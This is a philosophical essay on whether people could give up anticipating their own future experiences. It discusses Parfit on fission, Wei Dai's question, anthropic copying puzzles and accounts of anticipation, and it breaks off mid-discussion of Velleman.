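# Can a Person Give Up Anticipating Their Own Future Without Losing Much of What They Value?

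## What is subjective anticipation, and what would it mean to remove it?

Subjective anticipation is imagining a future experience from the inside and expecting it as one's own. People do this when they dread an operation or look forward to a holiday, and it also seems to guide their choices. Someone who puts off seeing a doctor and then decides to go has often pictured what will happen to them if they don't. Since the early 1970s some philosophers, Derek Parfit above all, have argued that whether some future person will be oneself matters less than nearly everyone assumes. The problem is clearest in imagined cases where a machine copies a person or a person divides in two, because it is unclear whose experiences the original person should anticipate. If anticipation is a poor basis for choice, a person might do better without it. How much they would lose depends first on what they would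 be giving up.

Suppose Anna Lind has a root canal at nine tomorrow morning, and her son Leo has one at ten. She is equally sure that both will hurt, and she may well be more upset about Leo's. But hers is the only one she pictures from the chair, expecting to feel the drill herself. The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, draws the same contrast between his own dentist visit and his daughter's. He quotes Parfit's remark that he might care more about his child's pain than about his own and yet could not, it seems, fearfully anticipate it. Weber takes this to mean that Parfit can dread the fact that his child will be in pain, but can't dread having that pain.

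Anticipation also differs from prediction. The dentist can predict Anna's pain at least as well as Anna can, without imagining anything or expecting to feel it. Imagining an experience from the inside isn't enough for anticipation either, since Anna can imagine being Napoleon, or being Leo in the chair, without expecting to have the experience herself. And anticipation can be mistaken. If the dentist finds that the tooth is fine and sends her home, Anna still anticipated a painful morning.

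Anticipation usually comes with prudential concern, the special concern that a person has for their own future, which is different in kind from concern for other people. Anna's wish that her own morning go easily is an example. Weber borrows a rough test for it from the philosopher Peter Unger: would a person accept some pain now to spare a given future person much worse pain later, even if their preferences were purely selfish? Anna would take an injection today to spare Leo, but she would do it out of love, so this isn't prudential concern. She would also take one to spare tomorrow's Anna, and would do so even if she were purely selfish. J. David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, distinguishes this concern from an interest in surviving, and thinks that Parfit sometimes conflated the two. They are distinct, since a person tired of life may not care whether they live to see next year but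 still not want to spend it with toothache if they do.

A self-locating (or *de se*) preference is about what happens to "me", "here" or "now", and a complete description of the world without those words may not settle whether it is satisfied. An impersonal preference is about how the world goes, and a person can state it without those words. Suppose that Anna wakes in the clinic with no memory of who she is. A schedule on the wall lists everything that will happen that day to the clinic's two patients: Anna Lind gets a root canal, and Berta Koch gets a cleaning. She hopes that she is Berta, but no further detail about the clinic would help her find out whether she is, because the same things happen there whichever patient she is.

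An impersonal preference assigns a value u(w) to each possible world w, whereas a self-locating preference assigns a value u(i, t, w) to a person i at a time t in a world w, so it can rank two positions within the same world. Weber uses such triples, which philosophers call centred worlds, to model what people imagine when they anticipate. An impersonal preference need not be impartial, though. "That Anna Lind not suffer" contains no "I", but it favours one woman over everyone else. As long as Anna knows who she is, she will usually act the same way on that preference as on "that I not suffer", which is why some people hope to restate self-interest in impersonal terms.

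### Dai's question

In October 2009, Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong (an online forum about rationality and decision-making), asked what people would lose if they gave up anticipation. He had been thinking about the underlying problem since September 1997, when he sent a probability question about copying to the Extropians mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), a post about what people should expect to experience if the number of copies of them can rise and then fall, prompted him to return to it. One solution Yudkowsky listed was to reject the idea of a personal future, which would mean that he could not meaningfully anticipate waking up tomorrow as himself rather than as Britney Spears.

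Dai was inclined to give up anticipation, at least in part. He thought evolution gave people anticipation and a sense of continuous experience, and that both will become harmful once technology can copy and merge minds. He wrote that nobody knew for sure that anticipation was irrational, but it was hard to see how to fix it for a world with copying. Meanwhile, updateless decision theory, which he had proposed that August, seemed to work without it. In this theory, an agent picks the policy that is best by its original view of all possible worlds, and never asks which experiences will be its own.

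Dai thought people couldn't simply give up anticipation because they specify much of what they want in terms of experiences they anticipate, and he saw no obvious way to restate those wants for an agent that anticipates nothing. Another forum member was also reluctant, saying that exchanging their thread of subjective experience for something else would be pretty much death. Dai replied that he probably wouldn't want to give his up either, although he expected to start making crazy decisions if he kept it in a world where people could copy themselves. In the October post, he compared this attachment to a believer's attachment to faith, and wondered whether anyone would give up anticipation or whether this was a limit of human rationality. When a reader asked about the problem some twelve years later, Dai knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on it.

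### Four kinds of removal

Dai's readers did not all mean the same thing by "anticipation". One took it to be the good or bad feeling that comes with thinking about a future event, and found the idea of giving that up as irrational about as sensible as giving up hunger. Another took it to be a method of assigning probabilities to future experiences, which might simply be a bad method. At least four changes in a person could count as giving it up:

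- Removing the further-fact belief: ceasing to believe that, beyond all the facts about bodies, brains and psychological links, there is a further fact about which future experiences will be mine.
- Removing the role in choice: ceasing to decide by asking what one will experience.
- Removing the priority: ceasing to give one's own future more weight than other people's because it is one's own.
- Removing the capacity: losing the ability to imagine one's future from the inside.

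Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* illustrates the further-fact belief with a case in which surgeons will remodel my brain and body, or replace parts of them, and someone will wake up tomorrow. I may not know whether that person will be me, but I naturally assume that the question must have a yes-or-no answer, and that if that person is in pain, either I will feel it or I won't. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a more famous case, in which a scanner on Earth records the exact state of all a traveller's cells while destroying his body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. Two people can agree on every step and still disagree about whether the traveller arrives or dies, and they think they are disagreeing about a fact. Someone without the further-fact belief thinks they only have to settle how to describe what happened.

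Suppose that Parfit's arguments convince Anna on the evening before her root canal. She can still picture the drill, ask for sedation because of what she pictured, and pay for her own sedation before she pays for a stranger's. She has lost the belief, but the other three remain. Whether they *ought* to remain is disputed, but the change of belief doesn't automatically remove them. Parfit's fictional traveller shows that feelings don't always follow beliefs. He believes that he will wake up on Mars but still hesitates, and he presses the button because he remembers his wife, who has often made the trip, grinning at his nerves over breakfast. Most people will recognise his hesitation.

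Anticipation's role in choice is closer to what Dai had in mind. Kaj Sotala, in a comment on *Lesswrong Philosophy and Personal Identity*, suggests that personal identity corresponds to nothing fundamental in the world, but that human brains contain planning machinery built around the question "if I do this, what do I expect to experience as a result?" A reader of Sotala's *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (2013) offered a mechanical version, which Sotala accepted as his own point. In this version, a system that learns from reward gains a part that plans using a model of the world. The model has to tag one of its objects as "self", because otherwise nothing specifies whose rewards the planner should raise. This is a guess about design, not a finding about brains. On this account, removing anticipation would require a planner that works without the tag.

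Such a planner could still predict. Steering the future requires a forecast of what each action would lead to, and that forecast can be in the third person throughout, so an agent could steer without anticipation, although some of Dai's correspondents worried that it could not. Anna could hand tomorrow's decisions to a written rule to accept whatever treatment leaves Anna Lind with the least pain over the next ten years. The rule would still give priority to her interests. She would still dread the drill and believe that she is the one who will feel it, but her dread would not affect the decision. Dai raised the possibility of a similar agent, which decides without anticipation and runs some separate computations to produce the feeling of it.

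Suppose only the priority is removed. Anna has one dose of sedative, and a stranger in the next room has an equally bad tooth. She tosses a coin to decide who gets the dose. She still imagines the drill from the inside, believes that the pain will be hers as a further fact, and asks herself what she would go through without the dose, but she counts that pain as one person's out of two. Her prudential concern survives as a kind of feeling, a dread she has only for her own pain, but it no longer carries extra weight against other people's interests.

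Weber's case of a man blind from birth illustrates what it would mean to remove the capacity. The man learns that a drug will cure him overnight and that in the morning he will get a flu shot with his eyes open. He can't imagine seeing, so he can't anticipate what the morning will look like. Weber thinks it is clear that he should still have prudential concern for the man who wakes up, and says the same of someone who will gain a bat's echolocation through surgery. In both cases the further-fact belief and the priority can stay the same. Most of anticipation's role in choice can stay too, since the blind man knows what a needle feels like and can use that to decide.

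But there is only one kind of experience that the blind man in Weber's case can't imagine. If a person lost all ability to imagine their future from the inside, they would lose anticipation in the full sense, and it could no longer play a role in their choices. They could still ask "what will happen to me?" and answer in words, expecting the experience as their own without picturing it. Weber's case can't settle how much guidance such a bare expectation gives. His conclusion is also about what the blind man has reason to care about, so it leaves open whether people in that position actually care.

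These distinctions clarify part of the exchange with Dai. Switching to another decision theory removes anticipation's role in choice, but it need not remove the felt sense of continuity. The forum member who called the switch a kind of death seems to have meant the loss of that feeling.

### Kept, rebuilt or lost

Three years after the original post, Dai (2012) put the problem in a more general form in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and furniture, and its goals refer to those objects. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the goals no longer refer to anything in it, and the program crashes. Dai thought human selfishness might be in a similar position. A person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "SELF" in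 their picture of the world differently from the others, but a more accurate picture may contain no object with that label. They would then have to translate their old wants into new terms. Dai suspected that no translation may be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, because the picture they start from is a hodgepodge that evolution put together.

The same idea gives us a test for each preference. A preference is kept if it never depended on what the person removed. Anna's wish that Leo's teeth be healthy is kept under all four removals. A preference is rebuilt if it did depend on what was removed, but the person can find another basis that they accept as a substitute and that leads to much the same choices in ordinary life. Otherwise it is lost. The result can depend on the kind of removal. For example, Anna's pleasure in looking forward to a concert probably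 survives the loss of the further-fact belief, but it can't survive the loss of the capacity to anticipate.

A commenter under Sotala's post gives a first-hand example of rebuilding. This person believes that no thread connects their present experience to future experience, and expects to vanish in an instant and be replaced by a being who remembers most of what they feel now. They want that being and the ones after it to be happy, an attitude they call "self-altruism". The result looks a lot like ordinary prudence with a different justification. But the commenter also reports being much less afraid of dying since giving up subjective expectation. This is one anonymous person's account of their own mind, so it shows little more than that rebuilding is possible for somebody.

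Commenters disagree on how common rebuilding would be. Another commenter under that post expected to have to redefine all the terms of their preferences, but then to find most outcomes the same. A commenter under *The I-Less Eye*, another LessWrong post about copying, argued that human minds encode a "huge chunk of preference" as anticipated experience, and that this encoding breaks down once "my future experience" no longer refers to one thing. Both can be right if the encoding breaks down only where there are copies and outcomes stay the same everywhere else.

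Preferences differ enormously in importance, so counting the ones a person loses won't settle whether they have lost much. Anna could lose the pleasure of looking forward to a hundred small treats and still think the change worthwhile. Losing the wish to stay alive would be more serious, as would losing any preference on which many others depend. Some important preferences also have to be separated into parts before anyone can apply the test. Anna's wish to see Leo grow up combines a wish that he grow up and do well, which she keeps, with a wish to be there herself, which may need rebuilding or may not survive.

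We have to judge how much a person loses by what they valued before the change. If removing anticipation also erased their desire for whatever it took away, they would have no complaint afterward. If we judged by their later contentment instead, any loss would count as small as long as the desire for what was lost disappeared too.

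## Where does anticipation fail as a guide to choice?

When Anna decides whether to go to the dentist, she can ask what she will experience if she goes and if she stays at home. This works because, either way, exactly one person tomorrow will be her. If a machine could copy her, she could no longer say how likely she was to have a given experience. A plan she made by anticipating before the copying could also look wrong to the people who came out of the machine, even though they anticipated in the same way and had learned nothing surprising.

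### Winning the lottery by making copies

*The Anthropic Trilemma* starts with a seemingly easy case. Someone stops a conscious computer program, copies it, and runs both versions, one of which will see red and the other green. Before the copying, it seems the program should anticipate each colour with 50% probability.

Adam Elga argued for this even split in 2004, and *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) reconstructs his argument. Researchers copy a man, Al, in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version of the case, both men wake up. In the other, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga thinks that whoever wakes in the second version should still be 10% confident of heads, since that was the chance. Let *a* be Al's confidence that he is Al when both men wake. The second version leaves two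 possibilities, heads-and-Al with weight 0.1*a* and tails-and-duplicate with weight 0.9(1 − *a*). The first possibility makes up a tenth of the total only if *a* is one half.

The 2021 paper accepts that the conclusion follows from Elga's claims, but points out that Al's information has changed in the variant. He is no longer sure that he is Al, and he has learned that his identity is correlated with the result of the toss. The argument works only if these changes don't affect his belief about the coin. It also concerns someone who has already woken up and doesn't know which man he is. A person about to enter the machine knows who they are, so it isn't obvious that the same 50% applies to what they should anticipate.

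Yudkowsky takes the even split for granted. He also assumes that more copies mean more experience, so three copies carry three times the weight of one. He further assumes that a machine can merge two copies by comparing their programs bit by bit and, if they match, turning them back into one.

Suppose Anna now runs on a computer. She buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and suspends herself before the draw. (Yudkowsky makes it a quantum lottery, so every ticket wins somewhere.) If she wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds so they can all enjoy the news, then suspends them and merges them into one. If she loses, she wakes up without being copied.

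| Time | Copies if she won | Copies if she lost | Chance of being a winner, counting copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the draw, before the copying | 1 | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 5 seconds after waking | 1 trillion | 1 | about 99.9% |
| 15 seconds after waking | 1 | 1 | 1 in a billion |

The middle figure comes from multiplying the billionth chance of a win by a trillion copies, which gives winning a weight of 1,000 against roughly 1 for losing. So Anna should be nearly certain that the next thing she sees will be a winning ticket. But a person who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen, and a loser has still lost. By the ordinary rules of probability,

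P(won at 15 s) = 1 × P(won at 5 s) + 0 × P(lost at 5 s) ≈ 99.9%.

Counting copies at fifteen seconds gives one in a billion instead.

Yudkowsky lists five ways out and dislikes every one he thinks is available. Anna could accept the 99.9%, but then she could use a little spare computing power to send her own future into the winning branch, though everyone else would see her lose as often as any other player. Yudkowsky calls this having anthropic psychic powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to him that Anna should expect to find after five seconds that she has won, and after fifteen that she has lost. She would then have to give up the equation above, while still believing, once she sees the win, that it will last.

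She could also deny that she has a personal future at all. Yudkowsky thinks this would make selfishness incoherent, and he doubts that a really selfish person could comfortably jump off a cliff, knowing that somebody else would hit the ground. He admits he can't let go of the question "What will I see happen next?" He also thinks the denial would be a fake explanation, because it would leave him just as confused about which physical processes experience anything.

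Another way out is to deny that extra copies add any weight. This creates a problem with Boltzmann brains, which random fluctuations would produce in a large enough universe, complete with someone's current memories. If the number of copies doesn't matter, a single Boltzmann brain that is about to see chaos has as much weight as all the copies that are about to see an ordinary afternoon. The denial may not even stop the trick, because the computer could show each of the trillion winners a slightly different scene, so that they count as different, and have them forget the difference before they merge.

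The last option takes quantum mechanics as a model. When a quantum system branches, the branches divide the original's weight, so even a trillion of them have the same total weight as the original. Merging also preserves the total. If copying people worked like this, the trick would fail at the first step. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable but can't see what similar rule could govern computers, where the number of processors running a mind can go up or down.

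Later work in epistemology makes the first way out look worse. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025) discusses someone who on Monday has little reason to think they are a brain in a vat. By Friday there are two live copies of their brain, and their evidence gives only about even odds that they aren't the one in the vat. Schwarz argues that they should keep the confidence they had on Monday, partly because people could otherwise manipulate their evidence to become more confident of things they would like to be true but can't control. Anna's lottery scheme looks like an instance of this. He makes a similar point about Fred, who walks through a copying machine that may or may not work. If coming out on the left made Fred more confident that it works, coming out on the right would have to do the same, and after enough trips he would be almost certain, which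 Schwarz thinks seems wrong. This doesn't tell Anna what to anticipate, but it is a reason to distrust any rule that lets her raise her hopes just by copying herself.

### Which future is "mine"?

Katja Grace argued in 2011 that the puzzle doesn't force anyone to give up a law of probability. Her version leaves out the merging and uses smaller numbers. Anna has an even chance of winning, and either way she first wakes as one person. She then goes back to sleep and wakes again as four people if she won, or as one if she lost. Four of the five people who might wake the second time are winners, which suggests an 80% chance that she won. Following the events in order gives 50%, because copying a winner doesn't change whether she won.

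Grace thinks each number is right for a different idea of "my future". If Anna's experience follows a single thread, which goes to only one of the people at each fork, she should anticipate a 50% chance of winning and a 12.5% chance of being any particular one of the four winners. A person who finds herself at the second waking, and knows nothing else, should still be 80% confident that she has won. These probabilities are consistent because most of the people who could be thinking this are not the one Anna's thread leads to. Grace compares this to family size. A person is more likely to come from a family with many children, but can't infer from this that they will have many children.

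Or perhaps all the copies are equally Anna's future, and she has a 50% chance of becoming four people. On another reading, "the chance that I win" means the share of her future selves who are winners. That share rises from 50% at the first waking to 80% at the second, because more people then share the winning past, so Bostrom was right about the original lottery. The equation only seemed to break because it conflated the chance of winning at the first waking with the chance of finding a win in one's past at the second.

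This removes the contradiction, but Grace leaves the question of which expectations are warranted for another time, and Anna needs an answer if she is going to choose by anticipating. Suppose she can arrange a good breakfast for either all the winners or all the losers at the second waking. The two options are equally good for her if her future follows a single thread, but the winners' breakfast is four times as good if she goes by the share of her future selves. One of Grace's readers held that nothing constrains this kind of probability apart from a theory of how to decide. Grace replied that she trusted probability theory and logic more than her intuitions about which decisions were correct.

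Rob Bensinger prefers the view that all the copies are one's future. His main argument in *When Is a Mind Me?* (2024) uses a teleporter like the one in Parfit's story. Nothing in the new brain marks it as new, and until the traveller leaves the room, the brain's state is the same whether or not the teleporter worked. So he thinks no physical difference could make the later experiences belong to someone else. He applies the same reasoning to two copies, neither of which is the "True Heir", and concludes: "You should anticipate having both experiences." He means that there will be two people, each a later version of Rob, not that one viewer would see both rooms at once.

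Knowing which experiences to anticipate is sometimes all the guidance a person needs. One of Bensinger's readers imagined a school that copies a student whose exams clash, so that one copy can sit physics and the other chemistry. The student should obviously revise for both. Another reader, less convinced, proposed a quantum coin with odds of 2^1,000,000 to 1 against heads. If every outcome happens in some branch, the student should apparently anticipate heads as well as tails, though it would be silly to prepare for heads.

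So Bensinger's rule needs weights, and the lottery puzzle is about how to assign them. He asks anyone who finds copying mysterious which concrete physical fact they think they are missing. They may not be missing any, but Anna could know every physical fact about the breakfasts and still not know how much she should pay to move one from the loser to the winners.

### Ninety-nine copies

*The I-Less Eye*, posted in 2010 by the LessWrong user rwallace, applies the even split repeatedly. In the story, the law allows up to a hundred instances of a person but gives all the property to the original. A customer wants the full 99 copies. The company's usual process would make them one at a time, always from the original, and tell each copy its number. The customer's chance of being the original would be 50% after the first copying, 25% after the second, and 0.5^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29, after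 the last. A prototype machine appears to make all 99 at once, which would give a chance of 1 in 100. The customer pays extra for the prototype and turns out to be the original. Then a friend points out that the prototype also makes the copies one by one, taking nearly three milliseconds for each.

Several readers thought the customer had miscalculated. *Anthropics*, a LessWrong post about the story, considers the case after two copyings, when there are three people and the customer's method gives a 1/4 chance of being the original. All three remember the first copying, but the newest copy's memory of it is false. Someone who might be any of the three therefore has a 1/3 chance of having the false memory and a 2/3 chance of having a real one. If the memory is real, they are equally likely to be the original or the first copy, so the chance of being each of the three is 1/3. By the same reasoning,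 with a hundred people the chance of being the original is 1 in 100, however fast the machine works.

But people in the story know more than this calculation allows for. One reader imagined that the original has a tattoo on the back of the neck, which the machine doesn't copy. After the first copying, both people give themselves a 50% chance of having the tattoo, and then they look in a mirror. The one with the tattoo goes back for the second copying, while the other sits in the waiting room, knowing that she doesn't have it. The two people who come out of the second copying again give themselves a 50% chance. Nobody ever thinks the chance is 1/3 or 1/4. The poster conceded that the post had problems and would need revising. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* contains a similar objection: after the 99th copying, the customer should expect a 50% chance of hearing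 that he is a copy, and multiplying the halves together was a mistake.

Both of the customer's probabilities are correct, but for different questions. Suppose all hundred people forget their numbers, and each bets a charity's money on being the original. The charity breaks even at odds of 99 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 100. Now suppose the original has an heirloom in a box. After each copying, if he still has the box, someone tosses a coin to decide whether he keeps it or the new copy gets it. The chance that the original has the box at the end is 0.5^99. The customer was thinking of himself as something like the box, an object that goes to one person or the other at each step, and the reader who came up with these examples thought that was the error. Before the copying, there is a 100% chance that the customer will be the person with the tattoo, since nobody else could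 be.

Relying on anticipation leads the customer to pay the surcharge for a difference that nobody, including any of the hundred people who come out, could ever detect. Whichever machine the company uses, the result is one original with an estate and 99 copies without one. Dai raised a worse case in a comment on the *Trilemma*. Someone who faces torture in an hour could spend the hour making copies of themselves who won't suffer it. If what they should anticipate depends on counting copies, making 99 would reduce the chance of torture they should anticipate from 100% to 1%. Yet somebody would still suffer exactly the same torture, and would remember having made the copies to avoid it.

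Anticipation can be a poor guide when a person wants something other than an experience. In *Duplication versus probability*, a messenger with urgent news for a general has fallen into a deep hole. The messenger can pull a lever that will create a duplicate of them at the top, or tear out the lever's wiring and try to climb up it, with a 50% chance of success. The lever is better because it is certain to get the message delivered. If copying were like tossing a coin, the two options would be equally good, since either way the messenger would have an even chance of ending up outside. The post concludes that asking where the messenger will "really" end up has no meaning, because everything that will happen is already known.

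That conclusion may be too strong once the lever has been pulled, when both messengers have their eyes shut and could bet on whether they will see dirt or sky. Suppose the lever makes one duplicate at the top and, five seconds later, a million more. One reader pointed out that if every messenger guesses "top", half of them are wrong at first, but only about one in a million are wrong after the later duplicates appear. Counting copies is a sensible way for the messengers to bet, but it doesn't follow that the messenger should have counted copies when deciding whether to pull the lever.

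### The copy who refuses

Dai described the other failure, which doesn't depend on any disputed arithmetic, in a comment on rwallace's story. A machine will copy Anna once and randomly label the two people A and B. A then gets a button. If A pushes it, A will be tortured. If A doesn't, B will instead be tortured for longer.

Suppose the tortures last one hour and two hours. Before the copying, Anna doesn't know which label she will get, so she gives each a probability of ½. If A is going to push, she anticipates half an hour of torture on average (½ × 1). If A is going to refuse, she anticipates a full hour (½ × 2). She therefore hopes that A will push. If she instead follows Bensinger and anticipates both futures, she compares one hour with two and still hopes that A will push.

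Then the machine runs, and A reads her label. If she pushes the button, she will feel an hour of torture. If she doesn't, B will feel two hours of it and she will feel none. So if A decides by asking what she will experience, she refuses to push, even though she remembers hoping that A would. Everything has gone as she foresaw, and she has learned nothing since except that she is A.

Dai expected most people in A's place to refuse to push, whatever arguments they had heard. He still thought an ideally rational A would push, because refusing would violate time consistency, which requires a person to carry out a plan unless they have learned something that gives them reason to change it. To decide this way, A must count torture as equally bad whichever copy suffers it, so her anticipation of her own pain has no effect on what she does. Dai concluded that anticipation leads to correct decisions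 only when nobody copies minds.

In a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives a version of the case without fear, which might otherwise seem to explain A's refusal. After the copying, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for "me" and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, an egoist who cares only about her own future experiences, and who has an even chance of being the chooser, expects ½ × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser is selfish and ½ × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser is generous, so she wants the chooser to be generous. But if the chooser is still the same kind of egoist, she will take the one unit, because the other option gives her nothing.

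The egoist can foresee this, so before the copying she would choose, by her own standards, to change how she makes decisions. This means she lacks reflective consistency. Some decision theories, such as updateless decision theory, avoid this problem.

### How much do these failures matter?

The obvious reply is that nobody can copy people yet. Rwallace didn't propose abandoning anticipation, because it works fine in the situations it evolved for. This seems right for Anna's root canal. Every choice she has ever made has led to one future Anna, so the button case gives her no reason to distrust her dread of the drill.

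The puzzle about probability doesn't need copying, though, because severe amnesia would be enough to produce it. In one version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes on Monday, loses her memory of it, and wakes again on Tuesday. Schwarz compares this to one person waking up as two, and thinks the woman should adopt a rule that leaves her indifferent between the two days. The button case is harder to rebuild with amnesia, because if she passes a longer pain from Monday to Tuesday, she will feel it herself.

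According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people already divide all the time, because every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* takes up the complaint that a person who knows this has nothing left to assign probabilities to. *Space-Time and Probability* defends the view that we can speak of probability even though there is no fact about which successor one will be. In ordinary life the dispute makes little difference, since quantum mechanics gives the branches weights that match what people observe. It starts to matter when some branches contain no successor. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates two questions: what should I expect to happen, and in which futures should I expect to find myself? If a quantum device will kill Anna instantly in half of the branches by weight, her answer to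 the first includes a 50% chance of death. Her answer to the second may be that she is certain to survive, as she can't find herself in a branch where she is dead. These answers can favor opposite choices. The physicist Sean Carroll would tell her not to take the gamble, because the branches where she dies are just as much in her future. The paper argues that no objective fact decides between these attitudes, although it finds the second more psychologically tenable.

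Rwallace thinks anticipation is a useful concept but not a fundamental one, like the concept of life. There is no single correct answer to whether a virus is alive, but people clearly are and rocks clearly aren't. Rwallace says copying doesn't help Anna win the lottery, because she still wins in no more than one out of several million branches, and that is what "winning the lottery" means if it means anything definite. If she means something else, she can make up whatever answer she likes.

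This is a good explanation of why the sums go wrong, and it makes the failure less alarming. But the customer still has to decide whether to pay the surcharge. If "will I be the original?" has no definite answer, they have to decide on some other basis, such as how they want things to go for the hundred people who will exist. On this diagnosis, then, anticipation still can't guide choices about copying, though its failure isn't a paradox.

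Dai's critics have a better reply to the button case. They say A and B are now different people with different interests, so there is no inconsistency to fix. One reader replaced Anna with a robot programmed to raise the number in an internal register. Once the robot is copied, the instruction is ambiguous. If each copy tries to raise only its own number, A will refuse to push the button, and a robot that makes plans before the copying will make some that it won't keep. If each tries to raise the total, A will push. Neither kind of robot reasons badly, and the programmer just has to specify which kind is wanted. Another reader agreed that Anna should commit in advance to pushing, but thought this would show only that the copies had made a bargain to look after each other, not that either cares about the other for its own sake.

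If that is right, A makes no mistake when she refuses. Time consistency is required only of a single agent, and Dai's argument depends on Anna and A still being one agent in the relevant sense, which his critics deny. But Anna still has a problem. She anticipated A's pain and B's pain as possibly hers, made the best plan on that basis, and can predict that A will break it by anticipating in the same way. To get what she wants, she would have to rig the button to push itself, or make sure that A will care about B's pain as much as her own. Either way, A's anticipation of her own pain would no longer decide what happens.

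## Whose experiences can a person anticipate, and does special concern follow?

Before the machine ran, Anna dreaded A's pain and B's pain as possibly her own. It isn't obvious that she was entitled to. Nearly everyone assumes that people can dread or look forward to only their own experiences, and Anna can't be the same person as both A and B. People usually assume something similar about special concern for a future person, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, seems justified only if that person will be oneself. Parfit challenged this with fission, in which one person divides into two, each continuous with the original in every way that ordinary survival involves.

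### Parfit's argument from fission

Some people have lost the use of half their brain and survived. Most people would also agree that if surgeons moved Anna's whole brain into another body, Anna would go with it. So she should survive if half of her brain dies and surgeons transplant the other half, at least if each half can do everything the whole brain did. Now suppose both halves live, and the surgeons put each into a separate new body. Two people wake up with Anna's character and plans, and both seem to remember her life. Philosophers often call them Lefty and Righty.

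In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit finds a problem with every account of what happened to the original person. If Anna survives as only one of the two, something must make her Lefty rather than Righty, but she has the same relation to each. If she survives as both, they must be a single person with two bodies, or two people who together make up a third. Parfit imagines them playing tennis years later without recognising each other, and it would be very odd to insist that one person was on both sides of the net. If she doesn't survive at all, Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure, since she would have lived if only one transplant had worked.

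He concludes that these are different descriptions of one outcome, and that the best description is that neither person is Anna, only because one thing can't be identical to two. If Righty's half had been destroyed during surgery, Anna would have survived as Lefty, and her relation to Lefty would have been the same as it is now. Whatever made that relation worth having is therefore still there, although identity is not, so identity can't be what matters in survival.

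In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit compares fission to the birth of triplets in a community where children are normally born as twins and suffer badly without one. Strictly speaking, none of the triplets has a twin, but their parents have no reason to grieve. He thinks people should regard fission as about as good as ordinary survival. It might be slightly worse, because the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both want to write the same book, or better, because one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher.

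Complete fission will probably never be possible, since surgeons would have to divide the lower brain without damaging it. But surgeons have already divided some patients' streams of consciousness by cutting the fibres that connect their upper hemispheres, a treatment for severe epilepsy. When psychologists flashed the word "hat" on the left of such a patient's visual field, his left hand could pick out a hat while he insisted that he had seen nothing. Building on such cases, Parfit imagines splitting his own mind for ten minutes during a physics exam to try two methods on the last question. In each half, his experience would seem to continue smoothly from before the split.

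The philosopher David Lewis tried to preserve the importance of identity by counting two people in Anna's body from the start, whom the operation then separates. He thought this allowed both identity and mental continuity to be what matters. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, denies that anyone can hold both views. Even if Lewis counts correctly, this doesn't help Anna much on the evening before, because both people are thinking her thoughts and neither can tell which room to expect.

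### The tension Parfit left open

If Parfit is right, Anna has reason for prudential concern about Lefty, who isn't Anna. But in the 2007 paper from which Weber takes the remark about the child's pain, Parfit concluded that people can apparently anticipate only their own experiences. Three claims that each look reasonable now conflict:

- Anna can have good reason for prudential concern about someone who isn't her.
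- She can have prudential concern only for people whose experiences she can anticipate.
- She can anticipate only her own experiences.

Parfit considered introducing quasi-anticipation, which would be like anticipation but without the presupposition that the experience will be one's own. The idea comes from Sydney Shoemaker's notion of quasi-memory, which is like remembering an experience but without presupposing that one had it oneself. According to Weber, Parfit doubted that quasi-anticipation was coherent, and he also worried that it would cover too much and no longer match psychological continuity. It would cover too much if taking away identity left only imagining a future experience from the inside, because Anna could then quasi-anticipate Leo's root canal as well as her own.

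Parfit had been more critical of anticipation in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He admits there that he wouldn't look forward to the life of a replica who took over where he left off, although he thinks that destruction and replication would be about as good as ordinary survival. He suspects that such feelings depend on an illusion about identity, and that once a person sees through it, they may weaken and turn out to have no ground. On this view, Anna shouldn't ask whether she can anticipate Lefty's experiences before deciding how to regard them. But then it's unclear what remains of a concern that was supposed to differ in kind from her concern for Leo.

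### Three accounts of anticipation

Weber's paper, which was still in press at the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2026, tries to resolve the tension by working out what anticipation requires. On what he calls the identity account, a person anticipates having an experience if and only if:

- they imagine having it from the inside;
- they believe that it lies in their future; and
- they are the person who has it.

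Weber tests the identity account on flu shots due tomorrow. He can anticipate his own shot but not his daughter Ani's, as the account implies. Then he supposes that he will divide overnight. Lefty will wake in a red room and get a flu shot, while Righty will wake in a blue room and get none. If Weber now pictures waking in the red room and feeling the needle, he seems to be anticipating Lefty's experience, even though he isn't Lefty. In another case, he wrongly believes that he is Joe Biden and hears that Biden will get a flu shot. He would dread this needle too, and if he learned that Biden was allergic, he would picture a much worse morning. Weber takes this as a sign that he is anticipating Biden's experience. The identity account implies that he can't anticipate either Lefty's experience or Biden's.

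In *Self to Self*, Velleman (1996) replaces identity with a causal link. To imagine being Napoleon at Austerlitz, he has to decide that the eyes he is looking through are Napoleon's, but memory requires no such decision. Suppose he has a memory of a desolate field and believes he inherited it from Napoleon, but it comes from a re-enactment he saw on Breed's Hill. Whatever he believes, it is a memory of Breed's Hill, and the "me" in it is Velleman.

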